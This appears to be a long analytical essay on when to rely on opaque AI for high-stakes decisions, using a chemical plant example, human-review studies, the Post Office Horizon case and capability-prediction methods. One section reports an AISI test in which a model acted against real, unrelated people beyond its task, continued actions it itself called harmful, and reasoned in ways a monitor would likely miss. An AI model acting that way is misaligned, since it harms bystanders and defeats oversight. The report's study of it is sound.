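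If the plant's reviewers caught errors at the same rate as the inexperienced radiologists, they would miss about 48 of the 60. At the most experienced radiologists' rate, they would miss about 32. The real numbers could differ a lot, since the experiment used a simulated AI and a tool that erred on 30% of cases might not stay in use for long in a clinic. The experiment suggests that experience helps, but not enough to make review dependable.

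*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) describes a larger experiment in which nurses had similar trouble. The participants were 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each assessed 10 historical intensive-care cases from a display of vital signs, laboratory results and other patient data, and rated their concern about each patient on a scale up to 10. Good performance meant high concern for patients heading for an emergency and low concern for the others. Participants worked under four conditions: without AI, with a predicted percentage chance of an emergency, with AI notes highlighting relevant data, and with both.

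Participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when its predictions were most misleading. A loss of more than 100% presumably means their ratings reversed, which fits the researchers' report that participants consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa. Nurses without AI handled some of these cases easily.

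According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), participants' performance fell sharply when the AI's prediction was wrong, even when the notes displayed with it did not support it. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which outweighed any effect the notes had. Most participants were students, and no real patient was at risk, so practising nurses might do better. But at least on an understaffed night shift, they would also have less time per patient than the experiment's format suggests.

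An average would have hidden most of this. If every prediction were either very good or very misleading, and the effects fell in the middle of each range (a 60% gain and a 108% loss), the AI would improve average performance as long as it was right more than 64% of the time. An AI that was right 90% of the time would raise average performance by about 43% and look like a clear success, even though nurses would do 108% worse on the remaining cases than without it. Morey and colleagues therefore want organisations to test people and AI together, and to report results separately for cases where the AI does well, does moderately or fails.

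Doctors may sense that something is wrong with an AI's answer and still fail to reach a better diagnosis. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors diagnosed rare blood diseases, then tried again after seeing a language model's answer. When that answer was biased, their second diagnoses were often no better than their first, and some were worse. They tended to rate biased answers as neutral or poor, so they had some idea of the problem. Showing them the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect. The estimates are very imprecise, so the study is better evidence that the problem exists than of its size.

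Even random advice from an AI can do damage. The Houston Herald reports two simulated drone-strike experiments in which 558 people saw a rapid series of images marked as enemy or civilian, identified a target, and then heard an AI agree or disagree at random. When the AI disagreed, people reversed their decisions 58% of the time in one experiment and 67% in the other, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%. The participants were students and members of the public, not trained military staff, and they saw each image for only 0.65 seconds. An operator with a full engineering file has far more information, if there is time to read it.

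Human review is probably weakest on the requests that need it most. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites evidence that people defer to an AI more as its answers become harder to check. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence, and the AI was wrong on 76 of them. Under one form of assistance, people were only slightly able to tell good suggestions from bad ones, adopting the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong.

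At the plant, reviewers might catch 90% of the errors on familiar requests, where operators know what a normal setting looks like, but only 20% of those on new ones. About 41 errors would then get through instead of 30, and 40 of them would be on new requests. A manager who tested the reviewers by planting errors in familiar requests would conclude they were excellent.

### What makes a missed error worse

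An engineer's mistake usually affects only one plant. In a shared failure, the same error occurs in many places at once because they use the same model, data or assumption. If 20 plants each have a 5% chance of a serious accident in a given year and the accidents are independent, most years will have two or fewer. If all 20 plants use the same AI and a single flaw in it causes the accidents, 19 years in 20 may have none, and in the other year all 20 plants have one.

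Both cases average one accident a year. But 20 accidents at once are likely to do more harm than 20 spread over two decades, because the plants compete for the same emergency crews, specialists and spare parts. The years without accidents also make the AI look safer than it is. A second copy of the same model, set to check the first, can miss the error because it may well use the same unsuitable calculation for the new product.

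A possible example comes from medicine, where hospitals across the United States adopted an algorithm from the software company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Later evaluations found it substantially less accurate than marketed, according to Scientific American. Epic says that studies in clinical settings found that the algorithm improved outcomes, and the company has since released a second version. The amount of harm is in dispute, but any weakness in the algorithm would have affected many hospitals at once.

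The harm from an error also depends on whether anyone can correct it in time. A wrongly set relief valve does no damage until the pressure rises. If inspections correct 80% of the 30 missed errors before then, 6 remain. If the AI could vent gas or start a reaction by itself, there would be no time for inspection, and all 30 errors would have their full effect. Delaying an action can therefore reduce harm even if neither the AI nor the reviewer improves.

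Finally, people need another way of doing the job when the AI fails. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes air traffic controllers who temporarily disable particular AI functions and go back to manual procedures when they judge the risk to be severe. They can do this because they are still at their desks and know the procedures. Morey and colleagues imagine a nuclear control room that has cut its staff after installing an AI warning system. The system labels a slow fall in coolant pressure as harmless, the engineer's corrections have no effect, and by the time colleagues arrive the reactor is close to a partial meltdown.

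The chemical plant could end up in the same position. If it lets most of its engineers go because the AI is cheaper, it will have nobody to review 27 requests a day when the AI turns out to be unreliable. It may then keep using an AI it no longer trusts.

### The Post Office and Horizon

In the British Post Office scandal, people trusted an opaque computer system for years while it harmed others. The system, Horizon, was accounting software from Fujitsu that Post Office branches used. It was not AI, but the case is relevant because the people who acted on Horizon's output mostly could not examine how it was produced, and treated it as reliable anyway.

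From 1999 the Post Office prosecuted sub-postmasters, who run local branches, and other staff for theft and fraud because the Horizon accounting system showed money missing from their accounts. Legal Cheek's *Legal presumption in spotlight* reports over 900 incorrect prosecutions. Courts convicted hundreds of people, imprisoning some and fining others or confiscating their property.

The Post Office relied on a legal presumption that computers work correctly. *Computer says guilty* (Green, 2023) gives the classic wording, under which courts presume, unless there is evidence to the contrary, that "mechanical instruments", which include computers, "were in order at the material time". Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had previously allowed computer evidence only with proof that the computer was operating properly, as Computer Weekly explains. The Law Commission, which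 advises on legal reform in England and Wales, recommended that courts presume this instead, and the presumption has applied since 2000.

In principle, a defendant could rebut the presumption by showing that Horizon was faulty. But a sub-postmaster could see only that the accounts did not balance, and a software error could produce the same shortfall as a theft. *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*, in Solicitors Journal, reports that the barrister Paul Marshall blames the Law Commission for assuming that operators can see most computer errors and cause most of them. On that assumption, if a sub-postmaster could not identify a fault, there probably was none, or the sub-postmaster had caused it.

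*The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly* (Bentham's Gaze, 2022) explains that earlier challenges to Horizon had failed to rebut this presumption, and that the financial risk of going to court deterred other people from challenging it. The computer scientist Harold Thimbleby, writing for the Bar Council, says that impressive computers seem reliable, so questioning them in court looks like a waste of time. He also describes the Post Office's management as in denial.

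The Horizon defendants had used the same faulty software, but courts tried them separately, so each case looked like one person with money missing. The software's unreliability was exposed only when many claimants sued together in group litigation. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser concluded in that case that errors in Horizon could have caused shortfalls in branch accounts. In January 2025, according to New Law Journal's *Computer evidence under scrutiny* (2025), the Ministry of Justice opened a 12-week call for evidence on the presumption.

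How far this applies to AI is debatable. Overtrust in a computer was only part of what went wrong, and Green stresses that nothing in the law excuses the conduct of the Post Office's managers and lawyers, or of Fujitsu. People also know that AI makes mistakes, which may make a court or an employer readier to question it. But programmers wrote Horizon's rules, so an expert with access to the code and records could look for the fault. Someone accused on the evidence of a neural network might get full access to it and still be unable to show why it was wrong. In that case, a presumption that the system is correct would be harder to rebut than it was for the sub-postmasters.

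### When people misjudge an AI's conduct

The errors in the harm formula include any change that the AI recognises as dangerous but approves anyway. The manager might have had good reason to think it would never do this. Work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, suggests that asking an AI how it will behave can produce a badly misleading answer.

In July 2026, while UK AISI was testing the hacking ability of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5, the model acted against real people who had nothing to do with the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm. The test conditions were unusual because the model had internet access and ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic uses on its general-release models, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*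 (2026) explains. The model went beyond the intended scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation and gave the model up to 16 pieces of information indicating that its target was a real, unrelated person. They then either let it continue or asked it about the situation. With about four pieces, the model said more often than not, when asked, that the action would be harmful and outside its task. But when allowed to continue, it did so at the same rate however much it was told, including in every run with all 16 pieces. Adding an explicit instruction not to act stopped it in 22 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in this experiment often acted in ways that they called harmful when asked.

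The researchers think the model engaged in a kind of motivated reasoning, probably because its training favoured completing tasks. When it argued that the person was not real, it often gave invalid reasons, and the clearly invalid ones all supported carrying on with the task. Their evidence about the cause is indirect, and all of it comes from simulated cybersecurity tasks. Newer Anthropic models took fewer harmful actions in a related set of tests, but they also suspected more often that someone was testing their conduct, so it is unclear how much it had improved.

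The result of 22 in 25 is encouraging for the plant because it suggests that a clear prohibition is much more effective than background information. But the other 3 runs amount to a 12% error rate, which would be far too high for work on relief valves. The manager would learn more from watching what the AI does in the middle of a long, difficult job than from asking it about safety beforehand.

Bad conduct can get past review in the same way as a bad calculation. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of a separate incident, in which an automated monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look justified. An operator who read in the plant's log that the AI had changed a setting for a training exercise might likewise accept the explanation without checking whether there was an exercise that day.

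## Whether a good record can replace understanding

The plant's manager trusted the AI after a month without mistakes, but that record was weak evidence because it covered only familiar requests. Suppose instead that the record covered several years and plenty of requests of every kind, and that the AI had made fewer dangerous approvals than the engineers had. The manager would still be unable to follow the AI's reasoning, and philosophers disagree about whether that would matter.

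### The case that results are enough

People already rely on many things they cannot follow. Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, points out that people decide whether to flee a hurricane without understanding the forecast, and that a patient would need something like medical training to follow a doctor's reasoning fully. Deferring to forecasters and doctors is still reasonable, especially when the stakes are high, so refusing to use an AI merely because it is opaque can look like a double standard. Ross reports that Zerilli and colleagues think many proposed rules demand more transparency of AI than necessary, while Günther and Kasirzadeh think a higher standard for AI is appropriate.

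Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and it is still unclear why lithium stabilises mood. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) discusses the philosopher Alex John London's argument that medicine often has no theory of why its treatments work, so doctors are in no position to demand one from AI. If a hospital chooses a less accurate system because it is easier to explain, some patients will go undiagnosed and others will have needless tests. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies because they believed that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed that less drastic operations worked as well.

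London's argument is about fields where people know little about the underlying causes. Engineers know why a relief valve of a given size can or can't release enough gas, so the plant would probably lose less than a hospital by insisting on reasons.

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, respond to the charge that putting interpretability first is a "lethal prejudice". They argue that clinicians may prefer systems they can interpret to more accurate ones they cannot, and that this preference alone gives designers a reason to build interpretable ones. An accurate system does no good if doctors ignore it. This argument supports accommodating doctors' undertrust, but it doesn't show that they are right to ignore the system.

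### Computational reliabilism

*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) offers a theory of how people can be justified in believing the results of computer simulations, which involve far too many steps for anyone to check. If justification required checking every step, nobody would be justified in believing a simulation's results.

Their answer adapts process reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. The philosopher Alvin Goldman illustrated this with an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup today and you still have it tomorrow, tomorrow's cup will probably be good too, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine is luck. In the same way, scientists can be justified in believing a simulation's result because the simulation is reliable, even though they can't follow how it works.

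Durán and Formanek require researchers to give reasons for trusting the methods by which they judge a simulation, whereas ordinary reliabilism does not require anyone to show that the process is reliable. The strongest of these methods are verification, which checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation, which compares its results with measurements. Researchers can also see whether differently built models agree, consider which techniques have worked or failed in the past, and consult experts. Expert opinion alone is rather weak evidence because it can be idiosyncratic.

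One example of agreement between models is a pair of epidemic simulations for Italy. One represented individual people, and the other populations linked by travel. They agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, and differed by 5% to 10% in how many people it would affect. But both models used the same starting conditions, so comparing their results could not reveal a mistake in those conditions.

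*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the theory to machine learning and stresses that reliability is more than a track record. In 2016 Wu and Zhang trained a neural network on over 1,850 identity photographs to distinguish criminals from non-criminals. It scored 0.954 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests it had originally found some real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán still considers the network unreliable, because who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and because the network had no connection to any accepted body of knowledge about crime.

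So computational reliabilism requires more than a good record. Somebody has to understand the subject well enough to judge whether the record measures the right thing, though nobody has to understand the AI's internal steps. At the plant, several years without an explosion would be poor evidence that the AI's approvals were correct, because most relief valves rarely have to open. Only someone who knew that would think to have engineers recheck a sample of the settings.

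A good record in one place can also be misleading in another. Durán gives the example of Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments. He says that it succeeded in the United States, but that only a fraction of its outputs in South Korea and Denmark matched or nearly matched local doctors' judgements.

### Whether this case is like the others

Someone relying on an AI has to decide whether its record applies to the case at hand. Durán, in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, discusses the Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up about 37 seconds after launch. Its engineers had reused software that worked properly on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5's horizontal velocity was too large for the 16-bit number meant to hold it. The software's good record came from a rocket with a different flight path, and someone who knew how it stored velocities could have spotted the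 problem before launch.

A defender of records can reply that the engineers needed better statistics, with separate results for each kind of case and a warning when an input is unusual. At the plant, a separate record for new requests would help a great deal, because it would expose the AI's weakness on them. But people can only separate cases by differences they have thought of. Each request also belongs to many groups at once, such as all valve changes, changes for products that give off gas, and changes above a certain pressure. The AI's accuracy may differ between these groups, and the record doesn't show which figure to use. Philosophers call this the generality problem for reliabilism.

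A neural network trained on hospital records rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. This was correct, but only because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the ratings to decide whom to send home could have killed people. A trial of that use might have revealed the problem, but knowing what the network had learned about asthma would have revealed it without putting patients at risk.

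Paul Humphreys, whose notion of opacity Durán and Formanek adapted, made the related objection that one sufficiently egregious error can justify withdrawing trust in a system even if it barely changes the error rate. Weighting errors by the harm they do, as the threshold L/(G + L) does, partly answers this objection, but it doesn't help with a kind of disaster that has not yet happened, because the record contains no example of it. Durán replies that such errors occur when one of the grounds for calling the system reliable was inadequate, incorrect or missing. That fits Ariane 5, where formal verification of the software would have found the fault. But Durán thereby concedes that past success was not sufficient grounds for trust.

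### Contesting a decision

People also need to be able to challenge a decision. If they object that the AI had false data, access to the data is enough. But if they accept the data and think the AI drew the wrong conclusion, Buijsman argues that there is no good alternative to an explanation, since nobody can rebut an argument without knowing what it was.

For some complaints, statistics can replace explanations. Buijsman cites Krishnan's point that the pattern of outcomes can reveal discrimination between groups even if nobody can explain the model. Similarly, the faults in Horizon came to light only when many sub-postmasters combined their cases. Henin and Le Métayer go further and propose letting people suggest a different decision rule, which the system then has to outperform. Buijsman objects that rules are hard to compare when nobody knows which one the AI follows. Even if an alternative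 gives better results, he thinks people need to know why, so that the same mistake does not recur.

An appeal doesn't have to involve the AI's reasons, though. If the plant's AI rejects an engineer's proposed change, the engineer can ask a colleague to decide afresh. This is a good remedy for single mistakes as long as the plant still employs someone competent to decide, but nobody learns from it how to correct the AI.

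Some arguments for explaining AI decisions do not depend on whether explanations improve outcomes. Vredenburgh, whom Buijsman also discusses, holds that people have a right to the information they need to pursue their goals within a system of rules and to hold others to account. A better track record could not satisfy this right, because people would have it even if every decision were correct. The right matters more for decisions about loans and jobs than for decisions about valve settings.

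### Combining an AI's answer with other knowledge

An engineer who disagrees with the AI has to decide how much weight to give each view, and overall accuracy figures aren't enough to decide this. Suppose the AI is right on 97% of requests and the engineer on 95%. Both of the following records fit those figures.

| Out of 100 requests | Record A | Record B |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 93 | 95 |
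| Only the AI right | 4 | 2 |
| Only the engineer right | 2 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 1 | 3 |

In record A, the engineer is right in a third of the disagreements, so they are worth investigating. In record B, the engineer is never right when there is a disagreement. Agreement is also less reassuring in record B, because when the two agree, they are wrong about 3% of the time, compared with about 1% in record A.

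Better statistics solve this problem if the plant records, for each request, what the AI and the engineer each decided and which was right. That requires engineers to keep deciding some requests without seeing the AI's answer. The record also can't cover one-off knowledge, such as an engineer's memory that a technician replaced a pump that morning. To tell whether the AI took the new pump into account, the engineer has to know something about its reasoning.

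People don't make good use of accuracy figures. Buijsman cites an experiment by Yin and colleagues in which participants agreed with an AI 81% of the time when told it was 95% accurate, and 75% of the time when told it was 60% accurate. In another, by Schemmer and colleagues, people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews. They were right 55.5% of the time without an AI and 53.9% with one that was 86% accurate, because they mostly kept to their own answers when it disagreed. In a study of 181 professional recruiters, those with an 85% accurate AI did worse than those with a 75% accurate one, and put in less effort. A company could avoid this by setting a rule based on the joint record, instead of leaving each employee to interpret the figures.

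This evidence shows that accuracy is not enough, but not that explanations would fix the problem. Buijsman acknowledges that common kinds of explanation have produced little or no improvement, which he thinks is because they don't make people understand the AI. He also concedes that there is no outcome-based argument against an opaque system that still leads to better results.

He proposes separating the AI's output from the final decision. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, one radiologist and an AI read each scan independently, and either could refer a patient for further tests. The plant could likewise have an engineer and the AI review each change without seeing each other's verdicts, and let either block it. Suppose the engineer would wrongly approve 1% of the 500 new requests each year, and the AI 10%. The engineer alone would make five errors a year. Together they would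 average one error every two years if their mistakes were independent, and five a year at worst. But the plant would save no engineering time on those requests.

### When to defer to an AI that outperforms experts

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, asks what people should do when an AI is in a substantially better position than they are to reach the truth in some field. He calls such a system an artificial epistemic authority if its users correctly recognise this advantage.

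One possible policy is preemption, which means replacing your own reasons with the authority's verdict. The argument for it is that if the authority is right more often than you are, mixing in your own opinion tends to make you less accurate than deferring would. In Kong and colleagues' data, for example, people did slightly worse with GPT-4o's help than GPT-4o did alone. But on the law school questions in Cohen and colleagues' study, people who saw the AI's explanations did better than the AI alone.

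Lange rejects preemption for several reasons. An AI with an impressive record may seem to have considered everything when it has not. It can shape what its users see and believe, which makes its errors harder for them to notice, and it lacks warning signs such as hesitation. A doctor who replaces their own reasoning with an unexplained verdict also ends up with no reasons at all. He therefore treats the AI's output as strong evidence to weigh alongside the user's own. The user should defer by default, but hold back or reconsider in any of these situations:

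- The question is outside the field in which the AI has proved itself.
- There is evidence that the AI is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider.

These conditions are sensible, but an opaque AI makes some of them hard to apply. The operator has to notice that a request is new before recognising that it falls outside the AI's field, and has to guess what the AI considered before deciding that it lacked a piece of evidence. People may also use the exceptions as an excuse to keep their own opinions. An exception improves accuracy only if users are right more often than the AI when they invoke it, which an organisation would have to measure.

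Lange hopes his account will also help experts keep their skills, since they must stay alert for exceptions. That seems optimistic if exceptions are rare, because an engineer who defers on 99 requests out of 100 gets little practice. Lange thinks few systems available when he wrote qualify as authorities, though some narrow medical imaging systems come close. AI has become much more capable since then, but greater capability does not by itself provide the other things he requires, which are sustained accuracy in the particular field, continuing checks and a way for users to detect problems.

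### Whether expert testimony is a fair comparison

A doctor's reasoning is opaque to most patients but not to other doctors, who can question it. The patient therefore relies on more than the doctor's record. Medical schools and licensing bodies have tested the doctor, courts can make negligent doctors pay, and rivals have reason to point out mistakes. If nobody can follow an AI's reasoning, no experts can question it the way doctors question each other's.

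Scientists routinely use results they cannot check because they trust the colleagues who produced them. Koskinen argues in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* that opaque AI challenges this picture of science as a network of trust. Scientists can answer for their own work but may be unable to answer for every step of a computation that nobody can follow in full.

These differences weaken the comparison, but institutions can reduce them. A regulator can license an AI for particular tasks, and the law can make its developer or operator pay for harm. Other AIs can act as rivals, although models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes. AI is also easier to test than a human expert, because testers can give it thousands of cases, or the same case many times with small changes, which would be impossible with a surgeon.

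A more serious difficulty is that the AI may not stay the same. Goldman's espresso drinker keeps the same machine, but developers often replace or modify their models, and an old model's record is only indirect evidence about a new one. Some models may also behave differently when they detect signs of a test, which made the newer Anthropic models' better results in the UK AISI tests hard to interpret. Aspirin works the same way in a trial as outside one, but human experts may well behave better when watched, which is one reason they face surprise inspections and legal liability as well as examinations.

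The comparison with experts supports relying on some opaque AI, but only if there is a good substitute for the checks that experts face. Blackman, reviewing the medical debate, likewise finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every medical AI that lacks an explanation.

### A theorem about trust and accuracy

A mathematical result sets a limit on how far an AI can be both capable and worthy of complete trust. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, prove that no AI can have all of the following properties:

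- **Accuracy.** The AI never gives a wrong answer, though it may say "don't know". If it uses randomness, every answer it has any chance of giving must be right.
- **Trust.** A group of people assume that the AI is accurate in this sense.
- **Human-level reasoning.** Whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, the AI has some chance of solving it too.

The proof uses the problem of deciding whether a computer program always stops, whatever input it receives. Call the AI A. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program, G, whose input is another program P and a log T that is supposed to record A examining P. G works as follows:

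1. It checks whether T is a genuine log of A examining P and concluding that P always stops.
2. If not, G stops.
3. If so, G runs P on the input (P, T) and then gives a different output from P's.

Anyone who trusts A can prove that G always stops. Checking the log takes a finite time, so G could run for ever only if P runs for ever in step 3. But G reaches step 3 only if A has concluded that P always stops. Since A is accurate, P stops, and so does G.

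A itself can never reach this conclusion about G. If it did, there would be a genuine log T of it doing so, and someone could give G the input (G, T). The log would pass the check, so G would run G on (G, T) and then give a different output from that run. This is impossible because both runs use the same program and the same input. G would instead keep calling itself forever, and A's conclusion would be false. An accurate A therefore has to output "don't know" on a question that people who trust it can answer in a few lines.

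People succeed here because they can use the assumption that A is accurate, whereas A would make a mistake if it used that assumption to certify G. This claim is narrower than Lucas and Penrose's well-known argument that human mathematical insight exceeds what any machine can do. Training a new AI to recognise G does not remove the limit, because the new AI has a corresponding program of its own. Panigrahy and Sharan prove similar results for planning and for deciding whether one point in a network can be reached from another.

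The theorem has little bearing on ordinary reliance. It shows that the AI cannot solve certain problems, and the ones in the proof refer to the AI itself. The AI could still solve a vast number of other problems, including every question about relief valves. When an accurate AI can't solve a problem, it abstains, which at the plant would mean calling an engineer.

The theorem also does not apply to an AI that is allowed rare errors, because a system that could give even one wrong answer is inaccurate by this definition. Panigrahy and Sharan also prove a version with a looser requirement, under which the AI's estimate of the probability that a program stops must be within 0.25 of the true probability. Even then, there is a program that provably stops with a probability of at least 0.99, but on which the AI always abstains. However, the AI must meet this looser requirement on every program,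 and an AI that is badly wrong about one program in a million does not. Neither theorem therefore rules out that such an AI could match people on every problem they can solve.

The theorem is therefore compatible with the kind of trust needed to run the plant. Operators who expect the AI to be right on 99.9% of requests already allow for some errors, and the theorem gives them no reason to expect less.

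## Predicting whether an AI will succeed at a given task

To apply the test p > L/(G + L), the operators need an estimate of p for each request. Their own guesses are unreliable, because people tend to expect an AI to struggle with whatever they find hard themselves. They can instead predict success from features of the task or use the AI's own confidence.

Being able to predict an AI's failures can matter more than a few extra points of accuracy. Suppose a plant is choosing between two AIs. One is right on 95% of requests and fails only on products that give off gas. The other is right on 99% but fails unpredictably. The plant could use the first safely by sending every request about those products to an engineer, but an engineer would have to review everything the second one did. For this reason, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) argue in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess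 AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* that organisations should care more about whether failures are predictable than about how many there are.

### What an average leaves out

Developers usually report a model's average score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions. DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 model, scored 79.8% on AIME, an American mathematics competition. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, point out that this figure hardly helps predict whether the model will solve a particular AIME problem, even one known to be very easy or very hard. It is also a poor guide to scores on other mathematics tests.

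Researchers often measure how well a predictor separates successes from failures by its AUROC. This is the chance that the predictor gives a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question the AI got right than to a randomly chosen question it got wrong, with ties counting as half. A perfect predictor scores 1 and a coin toss scores 0.5. Always predicting the AI's average success rate also scores 0.5, because every question gets the same probability.

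An AI's average score on a test depends on how hard the questions are. Prunty and colleagues compare such a score to a high jumper's record. If an athlete has cleared 85% of her jumps, nobody can predict her next one without knowing how high the bars were. But if we know that she can clear two metres, we can predict that she will fail at three.

Test designers sometimes make a benchmark harder by bundling easy questions together. An AI that gets 95% of simple additions right will get ten in a row right only about 60% of the time, although each sum is just as easy. Many benchmarks also measure something other than what their designers intended. Zhou and colleagues found that a civil service examination meant to test logical reasoning also required considerable amounts of almost every other ability. They also found that three tests of reasoning about time covered only a narrow range of difficulty.

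### Predicting success from the length of a task

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI, predicts success from a single feature of a task, which is how long it takes a skilled person. It introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages their successful times. It then runs an AI on each task six times and fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

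P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the time a person needs and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The AI succeeds half the time when t equals h, which METR calls the 50% time horizon. The horizon measures how difficult a task the AI can do, and not how long it can work unattended.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The longest horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. The horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months.

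Success half the time is far short of the 99% that the plant needs before it can use the AI unchecked, so the operators would have to know the 99% horizon. METR does not publish one, because measuring it would take many more tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. But the curve can be used to estimate it roughly. If the 50% horizon is 27 hours and the 80% horizon is 5.4 hours, the 99% horizon comes out at about eight minutes. The real figure could be very different, since this part of the curve has the least evidence behind it, but an AI can have a long 50% horizon and a very short 99% one.

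Tasks of similar length also differ in how reliably an AI completes them. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone with a two-hour task would not know which group it was in, and running GPT-5 again would not help with a task that it always fails.

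The horizons themselves are uncertain. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that correcting for errors in the human completion times could shorten the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 60%.

More importantly for the plant, nearly all the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR expects horizons for other economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude, and has found that AI does substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole. Its November update added some tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's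 staff considered none of the results useful. A 27-hour software horizon therefore doesn't show that an AI would review a valve change correctly, even if an engineer could review it in 20 minutes.

### Matching abilities to demands

ADeLe, a method Zhou and colleagues published in *Nature* in April 2026, uses 18 features of a task instead of one. Each feature has a written rubric with examples of each level, from 0 (not needed) to 5 and above. Eleven of the rubrics cover abilities such as quantitative reasoning, and five cover branches of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a question is, since a model may have memorised a common one, and how much material it contains. Both make a question harder without requiring more ability or knowledge. A separate score records how hard the answer is to guess.

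In one well-known puzzle, Anne moves Sally's marble without Sally knowing, and the solver has to predict where Sally will look for it. The puzzle may rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and the researchers compared its ratings with people's. They then gave the questions to 15 models. For each feature, they plotted how a model's success rate fell as the demand rose, using only questions where no other demand was higher. The model's ability on that feature is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. An ability of 4 means the model fails about half of the level-4 questions, so this score needs the same caution as a time horizon.

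Zhou and colleagues illustrate the method with an AI that has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. Suppose these numbers describe the plant's AI and a request to change a relief valve:

| | AI's ability | Request's demand |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial reasoning | 1 | 0 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 2 | 4 |
| Knowledge of natural science | 4 | 1 |
| Picking out relevant information | 2 | 0 |

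The AI will probably fail, because the request demands much more quantitative reasoning than it has. Comparing averages would lead to the opposite prediction, since the AI's mean ability is 2.25 and the mean demand is only 1.25. If the plant gave the AI reliable software for the calculation, the remaining demands would be well within its abilities.

This kind of profile can also explain results that look contradictory. According to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, the same model can score above 90% on one test of "reasoning" and below 15% on another because the second is much more demanding.

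### Assessors

Comparing two profiles by eye gives only a rough prediction. An assessor can predict more precisely. It is a second model, trained on the AI's past right and wrong answers to predict whether the AI will succeed on a given question. Zhou and colleagues built three kinds of assessor. One used the demand scores, one used a numerical summary of the words in the question, and the third was a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the full text. The table shows their average AUROCs across the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate models.

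| What the assessor used | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand scores | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Full text | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Summary of the words | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

On familiar tasks, an assessor trained on demand scores predicted success no better than one trained on the full text, though training took four seconds on a laptop instead of 300 hours on a specialised processor. It did better than the full-text assessor on unfamiliar tasks, but its predictions were still worse there than on familiar ones, especially for the strongest models. For OpenAI's o1, its AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline to gaps in the range of training questions and a shortage of very hard ones. If they are right, a broader set would help, but developers would have to keep adding harder questions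 as models improved.

Microsoft describes the method as about 88% accurate on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. The closest figures in the 2025 version of the paper are AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.87 on familiar tasks. AUROC is not the percentage of predictions that are correct, so it would be unwise to read Microsoft's figure as a 12% chance of a wrong prediction on an unfamiliar task.

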